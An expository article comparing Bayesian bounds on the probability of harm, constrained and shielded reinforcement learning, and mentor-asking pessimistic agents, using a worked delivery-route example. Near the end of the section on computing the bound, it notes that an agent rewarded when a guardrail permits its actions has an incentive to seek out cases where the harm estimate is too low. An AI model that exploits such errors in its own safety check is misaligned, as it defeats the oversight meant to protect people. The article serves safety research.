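# How bounds on the probability of harm compare with constrained and shielded reinforcement learning for AI agents

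## Agents, harm and what counts as a guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If a dangerous shortcut earns more reward than a safer route, an agent that maximises reward will take it, and during learning it may try the shortcut just to find out how much reward it brings. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that tries to prevent this. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reports that its literature had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years.

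Many constrained and shielded reinforcement learning methods either limit a cost while the agent trains or use a model of the environment to block unsafe actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead proposed computing a cautious upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm, and rejecting the action if the bound is too high. Researchers call the results of all these methods "safe", but they mean different things by it.

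### Markov decision processes and harm

The usual mathematical description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

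A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The *return* is the total reward a policy collects, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Harm needs a variable of its own, because a designer may not be willing to trade it against reward. A *harm event* is a yes-or-no outcome, written H = 1 when harm occurs. In an MDP, Bengio and colleagues suggest, one can obtain its probability by going through the possible next states, multiplying the probability of reaching each one by the probability that it is harmful, and adding up:

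P(H = 1 | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P(H = 1 | s′)

Here s is the current state, a the action, and the sum runs over all next states s′.

Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can calculate this number and the risk of any policy. But these probabilities are seldom fully known, so the designer has to infer them from data, and the inference can be wrong. The model can also be partly known. Brunke and colleagues, for example, split a robot's model into a part that engineers know beforehand and a part that the robot must learn. The methods below differ largely in how big the unknown part is and how they handle it.

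### Four ways to keep an agent from harm

A *guardrail* with a *harm bound* checks each action an agent proposes at run time, however the agent was trained. It finds the theory of the world that predicts the most harm from the action, among all those still plausible given the data, and rejects the action if the predicted harm exceeds a threshold.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* trains the agent to maximize return while keeping its expected cost, such as the expected number of harm events, below a limit. The limit applies during training, and the finished policy runs without further checks.

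A *shield* is a separate component that uses a model of the environment to block or replace unsafe actions, whatever policy proposes them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before learning starts and keep it active during training and at run time.

*Conservative policy improvement*, known in the literature as safe policy improvement, starts with a *baseline policy* already in use and a log of past decisions. It trains a new policy on the log alone, departing from the baseline only where the log holds enough data, and adds no check at run time.

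The methods can also be used together. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, combines a shield with policy improvement from logged data.

### The delivery example

An agent makes ten deliveries a day and chooses a route for each. Route A earns 1 and is harmless, and the designer knows this for certain. Route B earns 2, but each use causes harm with probability p, independently of the other uses, and nobody knows p. Even if harm occurs, the agent continues to the next delivery.

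The environment is a simple MDP, and the designer knows everything about it except one number. The state is the number of deliveries already made, and either action increases it by one. There is no discounting, so the return is the day's earnings. A day with k uses of route B earns 10 + k, so the return ranges from 10 (always A) to 20 (always B).

The evidence about that number is the log, which records 20 uses of route B, none of them harmful. The designer also considers three theories. A *theory* is one complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations and harm. Under the three theories, p is 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30 respectively. Before looking at the log, the designer judges their probabilities to be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These are the *prior* probabilities.

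Bayes' rule is the recipe for revising them. For each theory, multiply its prior probability by the probability that the theory gave to the data actually seen, which statisticians call the likelihood. Then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1. What comes out is the *posterior*, the probability of each theory after the data have been taken into account. In symbols, with τ for a theory and D for the data,

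P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) · P(D | τ′)

where the sum runs over all the theories τ′. A theory gains if it made the data likely and loses if it made them surprising. In the example, a single harmless use of route B has probability 1 − p, so twenty in a row have probability (1 − p)²⁰.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of 20 harmless uses | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
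| p = 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.818 | 0.4907 | 0.820 |
| p = 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.358 | 0.1075 | 0.180 |
| p = 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.00008 | 0.0001 |

The log of twenty harmless uses in a row almost rules out the most alarming theory, under which such a run would have a probability of about 1 in 1,250. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between the other two theories. The odds in favour of p = 0.01 over p = 0.05 were 2 to 1 before the log and are about 4.6 to 1 after it. That leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that p = 0.05, which would make route B five times as dangerous as it is under the leading theory.

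### What quantity the guarantee limits

Safety guarantees differ in what quantity they limit, with what confidence, under which assumptions, and whether they hold during learning or only afterwards. The choice of quantity is easy to overlook but makes a large difference. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common formulations. Some limit the expected total cost of an episode (one complete run of the task, here a day), one limits the probability that anything goes wrong in the episode, and others limit the cost at every step.

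For an agent that always takes route B, three of these quantities come out as follows.

| True p | Harm probability of one delivery | Expected harm events per day | Probability of at least one in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.401 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.972 |

A limit of 0.05 on the probability of harm in each delivery can still allow a probability of harm over a day that is not much below 0.5. The effect grows with the length of the episode. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a harm probability of 0.1 each together give a 0.93 probability of harm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common type of shield, which tests each action on its own, also does not limit the risk of a whole run.

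The last two columns of the table also differ. The probability of at least one harm event can never exceed the expected number of them, so a limit of 0.1 on the expected number also keeps the daily probability at or below 0.1. But a limit of 0.1 on the daily probability doesn't keep the expected number at or below 0.1. Suppose a fault makes every use of route B harmful on one day in twenty, and the route is harmless on all other days. Ten uses a day then cause 0.5 harm events a day on average, as in the middle row of the table, but harm occurs on only 5% of days, with ten events on each. The expected number is the same in both cases although the daily probability differs, and the daily probability doesn't reflect how many harm events occur on a bad day. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that the two kinds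 of limit are not equivalent. They add that many requirements in robotics, such as a cap on the chance of a collision during an episode, are naturally limits on probability.

Conservative policy improvement limits the loss of expected return rather than the probability of harm. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) defines a new policy as safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected return is no more than a margin ζ below the baseline's. If the reward counts only earnings, a policy that moves every delivery to route B can pass this test whatever the value of p. The guarantee bears on harm only if the designer writes harm into the reward, say by subtracting a large amount for each harm event. Even then, the guarantee is relative to the baseline, so a new policy may be as harmful as the baseline was.

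### Confidence and assumptions

Guarantees about harm often contain two different probabilities. In the claim "with 95% confidence, route B causes harm in at most 5% of uses", the 5% is a limit on the route's risk, and the 95% is how far the evidence for that limit can be trusted. The confidence level would be needed even if the risk were tiny. A guarantee can leave it out when the model is known, but is incomplete without it when the model is unknown. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds hold only with some probability, and that a higher probability generally means a looser bound.

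The number of decisions that the confidence covers also matters. Mestres and colleagues prove a limit on constraint violation that holds through K successive policy updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the chance of error allowed for each update. With δ = 0.001, that lower bound is 90% after a hundred updates and zero after a thousand. Someone therefore has to choose a δ small enough for the whole run. In this case a smaller δ requires fairly few extra trial episodes, because the number needed for each update grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

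Brunke and colleagues define three levels of safety: the system always satisfies the constraint, it satisfies the constraint with a stated probability, or the design only encourages it to. They put limits on expected total cost in the lowest level, along with penalties for violations. This seems a little harsh, since such a limit may well hold as stated, but it fits the fault example above, where an acceptable average still allowed days with ten harm events.

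They also write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formulation of the problem, and all four methods support this claim. The bounds of Bengio and colleagues need the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. In the delivery example, p must be 0.01, 0.05 or 0.30. If it is 0.15, no amount of data will give the true theory any probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and a prior of zero stays zero. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues can work from a coarse model if the model is conservative with respect to what the real environment does. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent behind a filter stays safe at all times, whatever algorithm trains it, but the proof depends mostly on the assumption that a perfect safety filter exists. Laroche and colleagues assume a finite MDP,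 access to the baseline policy, and a log from the same environment in which the new policy will run.

The example also assumes that the log records harm whenever harm occurs, because the twenty uses "without harm" are strictly twenty uses without a report of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one that predicts actual harm and one that predicts *recorded* harm. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well and no observation can distinguish them.

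### During learning or only afterwards

A learner that must use route B to discover its cost will cause some harm, even if its final policy is faultless. Wachi and colleagues therefore sort algorithms by whether safety is guaranteed during training, only after convergence (once learning has settled on a final policy), or not at all. Online algorithms learn by acting in the environment, and many of the best-known ones that limit expected total cost have no theoretical guarantee of safety in either phase. Several others have one only after convergence, and DOPE, a 2022 algorithm, is a rare exception that has both. Algorithms that limit the cost at every step typically have guarantees during training.

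Some results for the learning phase are stronger. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, its algorithm satisfies the safety constraint in every episode of learning, provided it starts from a set of policies already known to be safe. The value of such a result depends on where training takes place. In a simulator, a harm event during learning hurts nobody, and the concern is instead whether the simulator is faithful enough for the final policy to behave the same way outside it.

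Wachi and colleagues call offline methods inherently safe during training because the agent learns from a log and never touches the real environment. No guarantee about that training covers the risk taken to collect the log. If p is 0.05, sending the agent down route B twenty times to collect the data carried a 64% chance of at least one harm event.

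## Rejecting actions by a bound on the probability of harm

The simplest way to judge route B is to average the three theories' harm probabilities, weighted by each theory's posterior. This gives 0.820 × 0.01 + 0.180 × 0.05 + 0.00013 × 0.30, or about 0.017. If the designer tolerates a harm probability of up to 0.04 per delivery, route B passes. But only one theory is true, and if it is the one with p = 0.05, the average is about a third of the real risk.

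Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. A vote goes wrong if that person is in the minority. The highest harm probability that any member predicts is safe to use, because it can't be lower than the right member's prediction. On a large committee, however, somebody will always predict disaster, so the guardrail would reject every action. It therefore has to exclude the members whom the data have discredited while keeping the one who is right. The version of their work published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence uses one method to do this for independent data and another for dependent data.

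### Independent data

Suppose first that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as uses of route B are if p never changes. Suppose also that the theories are countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and are distinct distributions, and that the true one, τ*, has a prior above zero. Then a theorem published by J. L. Doob in 1949 implies that, with probability 1, the posterior of τ* tends to 1, so from some point on τ* has a higher posterior than any other theory.

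The guardrail looks for a theory that is both plausible and alarming. Write x for the situation together with the proposed action. The cautious theory τ̃ is the one that maximizes

P(τ | D) · P(H = 1 | x, τ)

Once τ* has the highest posterior, τ̃ predicts at least as much harm as τ* does. The proof is short:

P(τ* | D) · P(H = 1 | x, τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) · P(H = 1 | x, τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) · P(H = 1 | x, τ*)

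The first inequality holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the second because τ̃ maximizes the product. Dividing both ends by P(τ* | D) leaves the harm probability under τ̃ on the left and the true harm probability on the right.

In the delivery example, the products are 0.0082 for p = 0.01, 0.0090 for p = 0.05 and 0.00004 for p = 0.30. The product for p = 0.05 is narrowly the largest, so p = 0.05 is the cautious theory and the bound is 0.05. After three more harmless uses of route B, the product for p = 0.01 would be the largest and the bound would drop to 0.01. If p is really 0.05, there is a 31% chance that the first 23 uses are all harmless, and the guardrail's bound would then be a fifth of the true risk.

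This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the bound holds after some number N of observations. N depends on the data, and nobody can tell from the log whether it is long enough. Bengio and colleagues prove no general rate, but they note that each observation changes the logarithm of the ratio between the posteriors of the true theory and a rival, on average, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily two distributions can be distinguished from data. If p = 0.01 is true, its divergence from p = 0.05 is about 0.025 per use. At that rate, the posterior of p = 0.05 falls below 1% after about 160 uses of route B.

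Two of the conditions are also hard to meet. A learning agent changes its choices over time, so its data don't come from one fixed distribution, and Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independence unrealistic. If a designer lets p be any number between 0 and 1, there are uncountably many theories, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

### Dependent data

In the second setting, a theory is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and each observation may depend on all earlier ones. The posterior probability of the true theory no longer has to tend to 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below the prior, which is enough to derive a bound.

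The proof tracks the inverse of that posterior, W = 1 / P(τ* | D). W is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. In the example, suppose that p = 0.30 and the log is empty. The posterior is the prior, 0.1, so W = 10. The three theories together give a harm probability of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.051 for the first use of route B. If that use causes harm, the posterior of the true theory rises to 0.030 / 0.051 = 0.59 and W falls to 1.7. If it is harmless, the posterior falls to 0.070 / 0.949 = 0.074 and W rises to 13.6. The true probability of harm is 0.3, so the expected new value of W is 10, the same as its present value.

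The general argument is the same calculation in symbols. Let M(z) be the probability of the next observation z averaged over all theories, each weighted by its posterior. By Bayes' rule, the new W after seeing z is

M(z) / [P(τ* | D) · P(z | τ*)]

The expected value of the new W is the sum of its values over all z that the true theory allows, each weighted by P(z | τ*). The factor P(z | τ*) cancels and the M(z) add up to at most 1, so the expected value is at most 1 / P(τ* | D), which is the old W.

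Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits how high such a quantity can climb. If a supermartingale is never negative and starts at W₀, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most W₀ / λ. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a stock whose price never rises in expectation. If the price could grow by a factor of 1/δ with a probability above δ, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and make money on average, which is impossible. Here W₀ is 1 / P(τ*). Setting λ to 1 / (δ · P(τ*)) makes the ratio equal to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

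P(τ* | D) ≥ δ · P(τ*) at all times

A single δ covers the agent's whole lifetime, whereas the lower bound that Mestres and colleagues prove for repeated policy updates falls by another δ with every update.

In the example, the log of twenty harmless uses lowered the posterior of p = 0.30 from 0.1 to 0.00013, a factor of 750. If p really is 0.30, Ville's inequality bounds the probability of such a fall at 1 in 750. The actual probability of this log was about 1 in 1,250, so the bound is fairly close here. It cannot be improved in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the true theory assigns the first observation a probability of only δ, a rival theory assigns it probability 1, and the two make identical predictions afterwards. With probability δ, the true theory's posterior then drops to roughly δ times its prior and never recovers.

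A first harm bound follows at once. Since P(τ* | D) is at least δ · P(τ*), the true harm probability is at most P(τ* | D) · P(H = 1 | x, τ*) / (δ · P(τ*)). The designer doesn't know which theory is τ*, but replacing it in the numerator by whichever theory gives the largest product can only raise the result:

P(H = 1 | x, τ*) ≤ max over τ of P(τ | D) · P(H = 1 | x, τ) / (δ · P(τ*))

The largest product in the example is 0.0090. For δ = 0.1 and a true theory with the smallest prior, 0.1, the bound is 0.0090 / (0.1 × 0.1), or about 0.90. For δ = 0.01 the bound is 9, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound and then give a better one.

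### The plausible set

The better bound considers only theories that have enough posterior compared with the theories that fit better. Rank the theories by posterior, highest first, as τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on. For a number α between 0 and 1, the plausible set is

C = { τₙ : P(τₙ | D) ≥ α · [P(τ₁ | D) + … + P(τₙ | D)] }

A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The top-ranked theory always qualifies. The set can't have more than 1/α members, because the nth-ranked theory has at most 1/n of the combined posterior of the first n theories.

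If α is smaller than δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory τ* is in the set at all times. By Ville's inequality, its posterior stays at or above δ · P(τ*) with that probability, and so above α. The sum in square brackets is at most 1, so α times the sum is at most α, and τ* always passes the test. The harm bound is the largest harm probability that any theory in the set predicts, so when the set includes τ*, the bound is at least as high as the true probability for every action and situation at once.

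The condition on α is needed because δ · P(τ*) is the only floor the proof gives for the posterior of the true theory. With a higher α, the test could exclude the true theory even in runs where its posterior never fell below that floor. The floor depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. With three theories, the designer can use the smallest prior, 0.1. With infinitely many theories, there is no smallest prior, because the priors must add up to 1 and so become arbitrarily small. Any fixed α then gives the guarantee only if the true theory has a prior above α/δ, and the designer has to guess whether it does. A larger collection of theories is more likely to contain the true one, but it usually gives each theory a lower prior. This requires a smaller α, which tends to raise the bound on the probability of harm.

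For δ = 0.1, α has to be just under 0.01. The set then includes the theory p = 0.05, which has a posterior of 0.180, and excludes p = 0.30, which has a posterior of 0.00013. For δ = 0.001, α has to be just under 0.0001, and the set also includes p = 0.30. That theory enters the set when δ falls to about 0.0013.

| Way of judging route B | Result | Limit of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.017 | accept |
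| Cautious theory for independent data | 0.05 | reject |
| Plausible set, δ = 0.1 | 0.05 | reject |
| Plausible set, δ = 0.001 | 0.30 | reject |
| Weak bound, δ = 0.1 | 0.90 | reject |

If the designer's priors are right, a posterior of 0.00013 is far too small to justify a bound of 0.30. The average of 0.017 is then the correct probability of harm given everything the designer knows, and the plausible set is needlessly strict. But the plausible-set bound holds with probability 1 − δ whichever of the three theories is true, provided that theory's prior is at least 0.1, even if the priors are far from the real frequency of dangerous routes. This seems the main reason to prefer the bound in a new environment, where the priors are largely guesswork.

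### When a rejection never ends

If p is 0.01, rejecting route B is a mistake, and the agent loses up to 10 a day, half of what it could earn. More data would correct the mistake. For δ = 0.1, the theory p = 0.05 drops out of the plausible set after 95 harmless uses in a row, 75 more than the log holds, and the bound falls to 0.01. A harm event before then would favour p = 0.05 by a factor of 5, so about 39 more harmless uses would be needed.

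None of this will happen, because the guardrail blocks route B. The agent always takes route A, and its deliveries don't change the posterior because all three theories agree about that route. On the thousandth day, the log still shows twenty uses and the bound is still 0.05.

Bengio and colleagues list *overcaution*, the rejection of actions that are safe enough, as their first open problem. They note that some simple theories may treat harmless actions as harmful and still be consistent with an arbitrarily large dataset. The theorem limits how often the bound is too low, but not how often it is too high. In their bandit experiment, the guardrail rejected almost all actions when α was small.

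An ordinary learner would try route B and see what happens. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial and error works only if every mistake can be repaired, and that most of learning theory assumes this, explicitly or implicitly. It proposes instead giving the agent a supervisor it can ask for help. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest a *mentor* who demonstrates harmless behaviour, citing earlier work by one of them.

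### A pessimistic agent that asks a mentor

That earlier work is *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). Its agent builds caution into how it chooses actions, rather than relying on a separate guardrail. At any step, it can let the mentor (a person or a policy already known to be safe) choose the action instead.

The agent keeps a posterior over theories of the world and another over theories of how the mentor behaves.

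1. It goes down the list of world theories, from the most to the least probable, until their combined posterior exceeds a fixed share β, for example 95%.
2. It finds the policy whose worst expected return under these theories is highest. This return is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world theory and one mentor theory at random from the two posteriors and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world.
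4. It asks the mentor if this amount exceeds the pessimistic value plus a positive random number, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The agent considers only reward, so in the delivery example the designer has to include harm in the reward. Suppose each harm event subtracts 30 from the reward. Using route B is then worth 2 − 30p, which is 1.7, 0.5 or −7 under the three theories, while using route A is worth 1. With β = 0.8, the agent needs to consider only the leading theory, and it takes route B. With β = 0.95, it also has to consider p = 0.05, under which route B is worth less than route A, so it takes route A.

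Now add a dispatcher who is known to choose route B half the time. In a world with p = 0.01 the dispatcher's choices are worth 1.35 per delivery, more than the agent's pessimistic value of 1. The agent draws this world 82% of the time, and if the random number is below 0.35, it asks. Whenever the dispatcher then picks route B, the log gets a new entry. After 35 more harmless uses, the posterior of p = 0.01 passes 95% and the agent starts to take route B unaided. (The theorems need rewards between 0 and 1, but rescaling doesn't change these comparisons as long as the random number is on the same scale.)

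The dispatcher's trials are no safer than the agent's would have been. If p = 0.01, the chance of at least one harm event in 35 uses is about 30%, and if p = 0.05 it is 83%. The mentor helps because someone who knows more or has the authority to take risks makes the decision. A dispatcher who always takes route A would earn the same as the agent, so the agent wouldn't ask and would keep rejecting the action.

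Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy is in the long run at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. Both results describe the limit and don't give a number of requests after which the agent can manage alone. Cohen and Hutter explain that they know of no finite performance bounds for agents in fully general environments. They add that total regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy) can't be bounded there, because an environment can contain traps from which an agent cannot recover.

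Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Take any event E that a computer could recognize from the history within certain limits on time and memory. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

the agent never causes E for the first time, so if E ever happens, it first happens through an action of the mentor. Here w is the prior of the true theory, and c is the prior of a certain doomsday theory divided by w. The doomsday theory agrees with the truth in every respect until E happens, and says that all rewards are zero from then on. As long as E hasn't happened, the two theories predict the same observations, so no data can change the ratio of their posteriors. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always has the doomsday theory among those it considers, and it avoids E because under that theory E costs it everything.

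The theorem is attractive because the designer doesn't need to describe E, or even think of it. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues needs a harm variable H, whereas this agent avoids unprecedented events of every kind that its theories can express. The proof also shows why the agent is overcautious. Even a harmless new action has its own doomsday theory, which experience can't refute until someone tries the action. The mechanism that makes the agent safe therefore also makes it keep rejecting harmless new actions unless the mentor is willing to try them.

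The required pessimism can be extreme. If c and w are both 0.01, β must be at least 0.999995 for a 95% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true theory's posterior is already large when the agent takes over. They assume that the true environment and the true mentor policy are among the agent's theories, and that every reward the agent actually receives is above some positive minimum.

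Even an extremely pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, with rewards of 1 and ½. Whatever β is, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run. But an event that is rare under the mentor may also become common under the agent. The protection is stronger for actions the mentor would never take. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent avoids all of them approaches 1, again provided a computer can recognize them within the limits.

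The later paper *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) bounds how often the agent asks a mentor for help. In the first T steps, the expected number of steps spent exploring with the mentor is at most of the order of T^(2/3) · log T. If the constant factor in this bound were 1, it would be about 14% of the first million steps and 2% of the first billion. The agent also defers to a mentor for safety only a constant number of times. These bounds improve on a guarantee that the probability of asking tends to zero at an unknown speed, but they could still mean a lot of work for a human mentor.

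### Imitation with the same set

A designer who only wants the agent to behave as the mentor would can drop the reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the plausible-set test to theories about the demonstrator, the person whom the agent imitates. The test first appeared in this paper, and Bengio and colleagues adapted their result from it.

The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory in the set gives it. These probabilities generally add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose, so it asks more often when the theories disagree more. Suppose a dispatcher chooses between routes A and B, and one plausible theory has the dispatcher choosing B 50% of the time and another 20%. The imitator then takes route A with probability 0.5, takes route B with probability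 0.2, and asks with probability 0.3.

The true theory of the demonstrator stays in the set for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior. The bound on asking is as follows, with θ for the probability of asking at a given step and |A| for the number of actions:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the sum is finite over an endless run, θ has to shrink, although the total number of requests may still be infinite. The bound is very loose. With two routes, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 500 million, so an imitator could ask at every step for that many deliveries, or about 138,000 years at ten a day, without exceeding it. Cohen and colleagues are unsure whether the dependence on the cube of α can be improved.

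In the paper's toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency and chooses among about half a million theories of the demonstrator, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average (1.5% of the steps), and no client quit. That average is far below the theorem's bound, which is about 10⁵⁰ for this case if all theories start with equal priors. However, the half million theories included the true demonstrator by construction, so there was no risk that none of them would fit the person well.

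If the environment reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it, events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. The general formula for this safety result again gives a weak bound. With the numbers above, even for a single step, the bound is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about 10⁻³⁴⁵. An intermediate step in the proof gives a more useful bound for short runs. As long as the true theory is in the set, the imitator chooses an action by itself no more often than the demonstrator would, and it hands over the choice to the demonstrator with probability θ. The total probability of any action is therefore at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, which is at most twice. Over a day of ten deliveries, a bad event is at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it would have been with the demonstrator in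 charge, and this limit is much lower once the imitator rarely hands over the choice.

Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses: the need for a set of theories that includes the truth and the need for a good choice of α. They recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true theory but can't offer general guidance on estimating that prior, and such guidance is also missing for the harm bound.

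### Computing the bound

With three theories, calculating the posterior takes a few multiplications. Bengio and colleagues could still calculate it exactly in their experiment, which had 1,024 combinations of unknown features. For a realistic agent, estimating the posterior is one problem, and finding the theory in the plausible set under which harm is most probable is another.

Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for the pessimistic agent comes within a chosen error of the ideal agent, but it goes through every possible history up to a certain horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. If each step has two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8⁴⁴ histories, or about 5 × 10³⁹. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only for very simple sets of theories and offer it as a model for approximations.

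Bengio and colleagues hope to estimate the posterior with amortized inference, which trains a neural network in advance to produce approximate posteriors quickly instead of solving each inference problem from scratch. They cite work that does this for causal structures and for language models. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* adds that these estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, without unlimited data. More computing power can therefore reduce estimation error, but it doesn't make the guardrail less overcautious. In the delivery example, the true posterior probability of p = 0.05 is 0.180 however much computing power the designer has, so the guardrail still rejects route B.

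Finding the cautious theory requires approximating the plausible set, which Bengio and colleagues warn is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. An obvious method is to draw theories at random from the posterior and keep the one that gives the highest probability of harm. In the example, the theory p = 0.30 comes up about once in 7,500 draws, so it takes about 22,500 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it. For δ = 0.001, missing this theory lowers the bound from 0.30 to 0.05, which dangerously understates the risk. They suggest sampling at a low or gradually falling "temperature", a standard optimization technique that concentrates the draws on high-scoring candidates. They also consider bounds from partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, because a complete theory of the world would be too large to search over.

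The theorems so far assume an exact posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) tries to allow for error in the estimates. Its guardrail withholds a prediction if making it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a trigger value or more compared with withholding it. The designer sets the trigger low enough to leave room for estimation error. Its theorems then limit the probability that training produces a predictor whose guarded use raises the log-odds of harm by more than a level that people have chosen. That level applies to a whole course of events rather than one action, so it avoids some of the difficulty with risks that add up over a day. But it limits only the increase in log-odds, so the risk it permits depends on how dangerous it is to withhold every prediction. For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 is almost the same on the log-odds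 scale as a rise from one in a million to five in a million.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct the harm bound for the errors of a learned estimator. Random errors may be easier to correct than those an agent learns to exploit. An agent that gets more reward when the guardrail allows its actions has an incentive to find cases where the estimate is too low, and they ask how to make sure it hasn't learned to do so.

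## Constrained reinforcement learning

In the delivery example, the guardrail checks each use of route B separately and rejects every one. Constrained reinforcement learning instead limits expected harm over the whole day. If the designer sets the limit at 0.1 expected harm events a day, the agent may use route B some of the time, and how often depends on p.

### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost signal next to the reward. The cost might be 1 when a harm event occurs and 0 otherwise. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost and d the limit, the problem is to

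maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The designer can add further costs, each with its own limit. A policy that respects all of them is *feasible*.

For finite problems with a known model, Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, reduced this to a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. The unknowns are how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. In the example, let xᵢ be the probability that the agent takes route B for delivery i. Each use adds 1 to the day's return and p to its expected harm, so the program is to

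maximize 10 + x₁ + … + x₁₀ subject to p · (x₁ + … + x₁₀) ≤ 0.1

with every xᵢ between 0 and 1. If the designer knows that p = 0.05, the agent may use route B twice a day on average, for a return of 12. With p = 0.01 it may always use route B and earn 20, and with p = 0.30 it may use it once every three days and earn 10.33 a day.

Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy may have to choose at random when there are several constraints. A single constraint can also make this necessary. For example, if p were 0.03, three uses a day would leave part of the budget unused and four would exceed it, so the best policy would choose randomly between three and four.

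The agent can also use the budget very unevenly across days. Suppose each morning it decides at random, with probability 1/5, to use route B for all ten deliveries that day. It still uses route B twice a day on average and earns an average of 12 a day. If p = 0.05, it also still causes an average of 0.1 harm events a day, but each day spent entirely on route B carries a 40% chance of harm. Under the constraint, this policy is equivalent to using route B twice every day.

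### The Lagrangian method

The linear program needs the transition probabilities and a list of all states. A learning agent usually has neither, and must estimate return and cost from what happens when it acts. The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price λ per unit of cost, called the multiplier, and alternates between two steps:

1. *Policy step.* Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, using any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
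2. *Multiplier step.* Measure the policy's cost and change λ to λ + α · (J_C(π) − d), or to 0 if the result is negative. The number α sets the size of the step.

The multiplier λ therefore rises while the agent exceeds the harm limit and falls while it is under the limit. In the example, each use of route B is worth 2 − λp after the penalty, and each use of route A is worth 1. For p = 0.05, the two are equal at λ = 20, which is the correct value. This is also the reward gained per unit of additional permitted harm, because raising the limit by 0.05 allows one more use of route B in place of route A, which earns 1 more.

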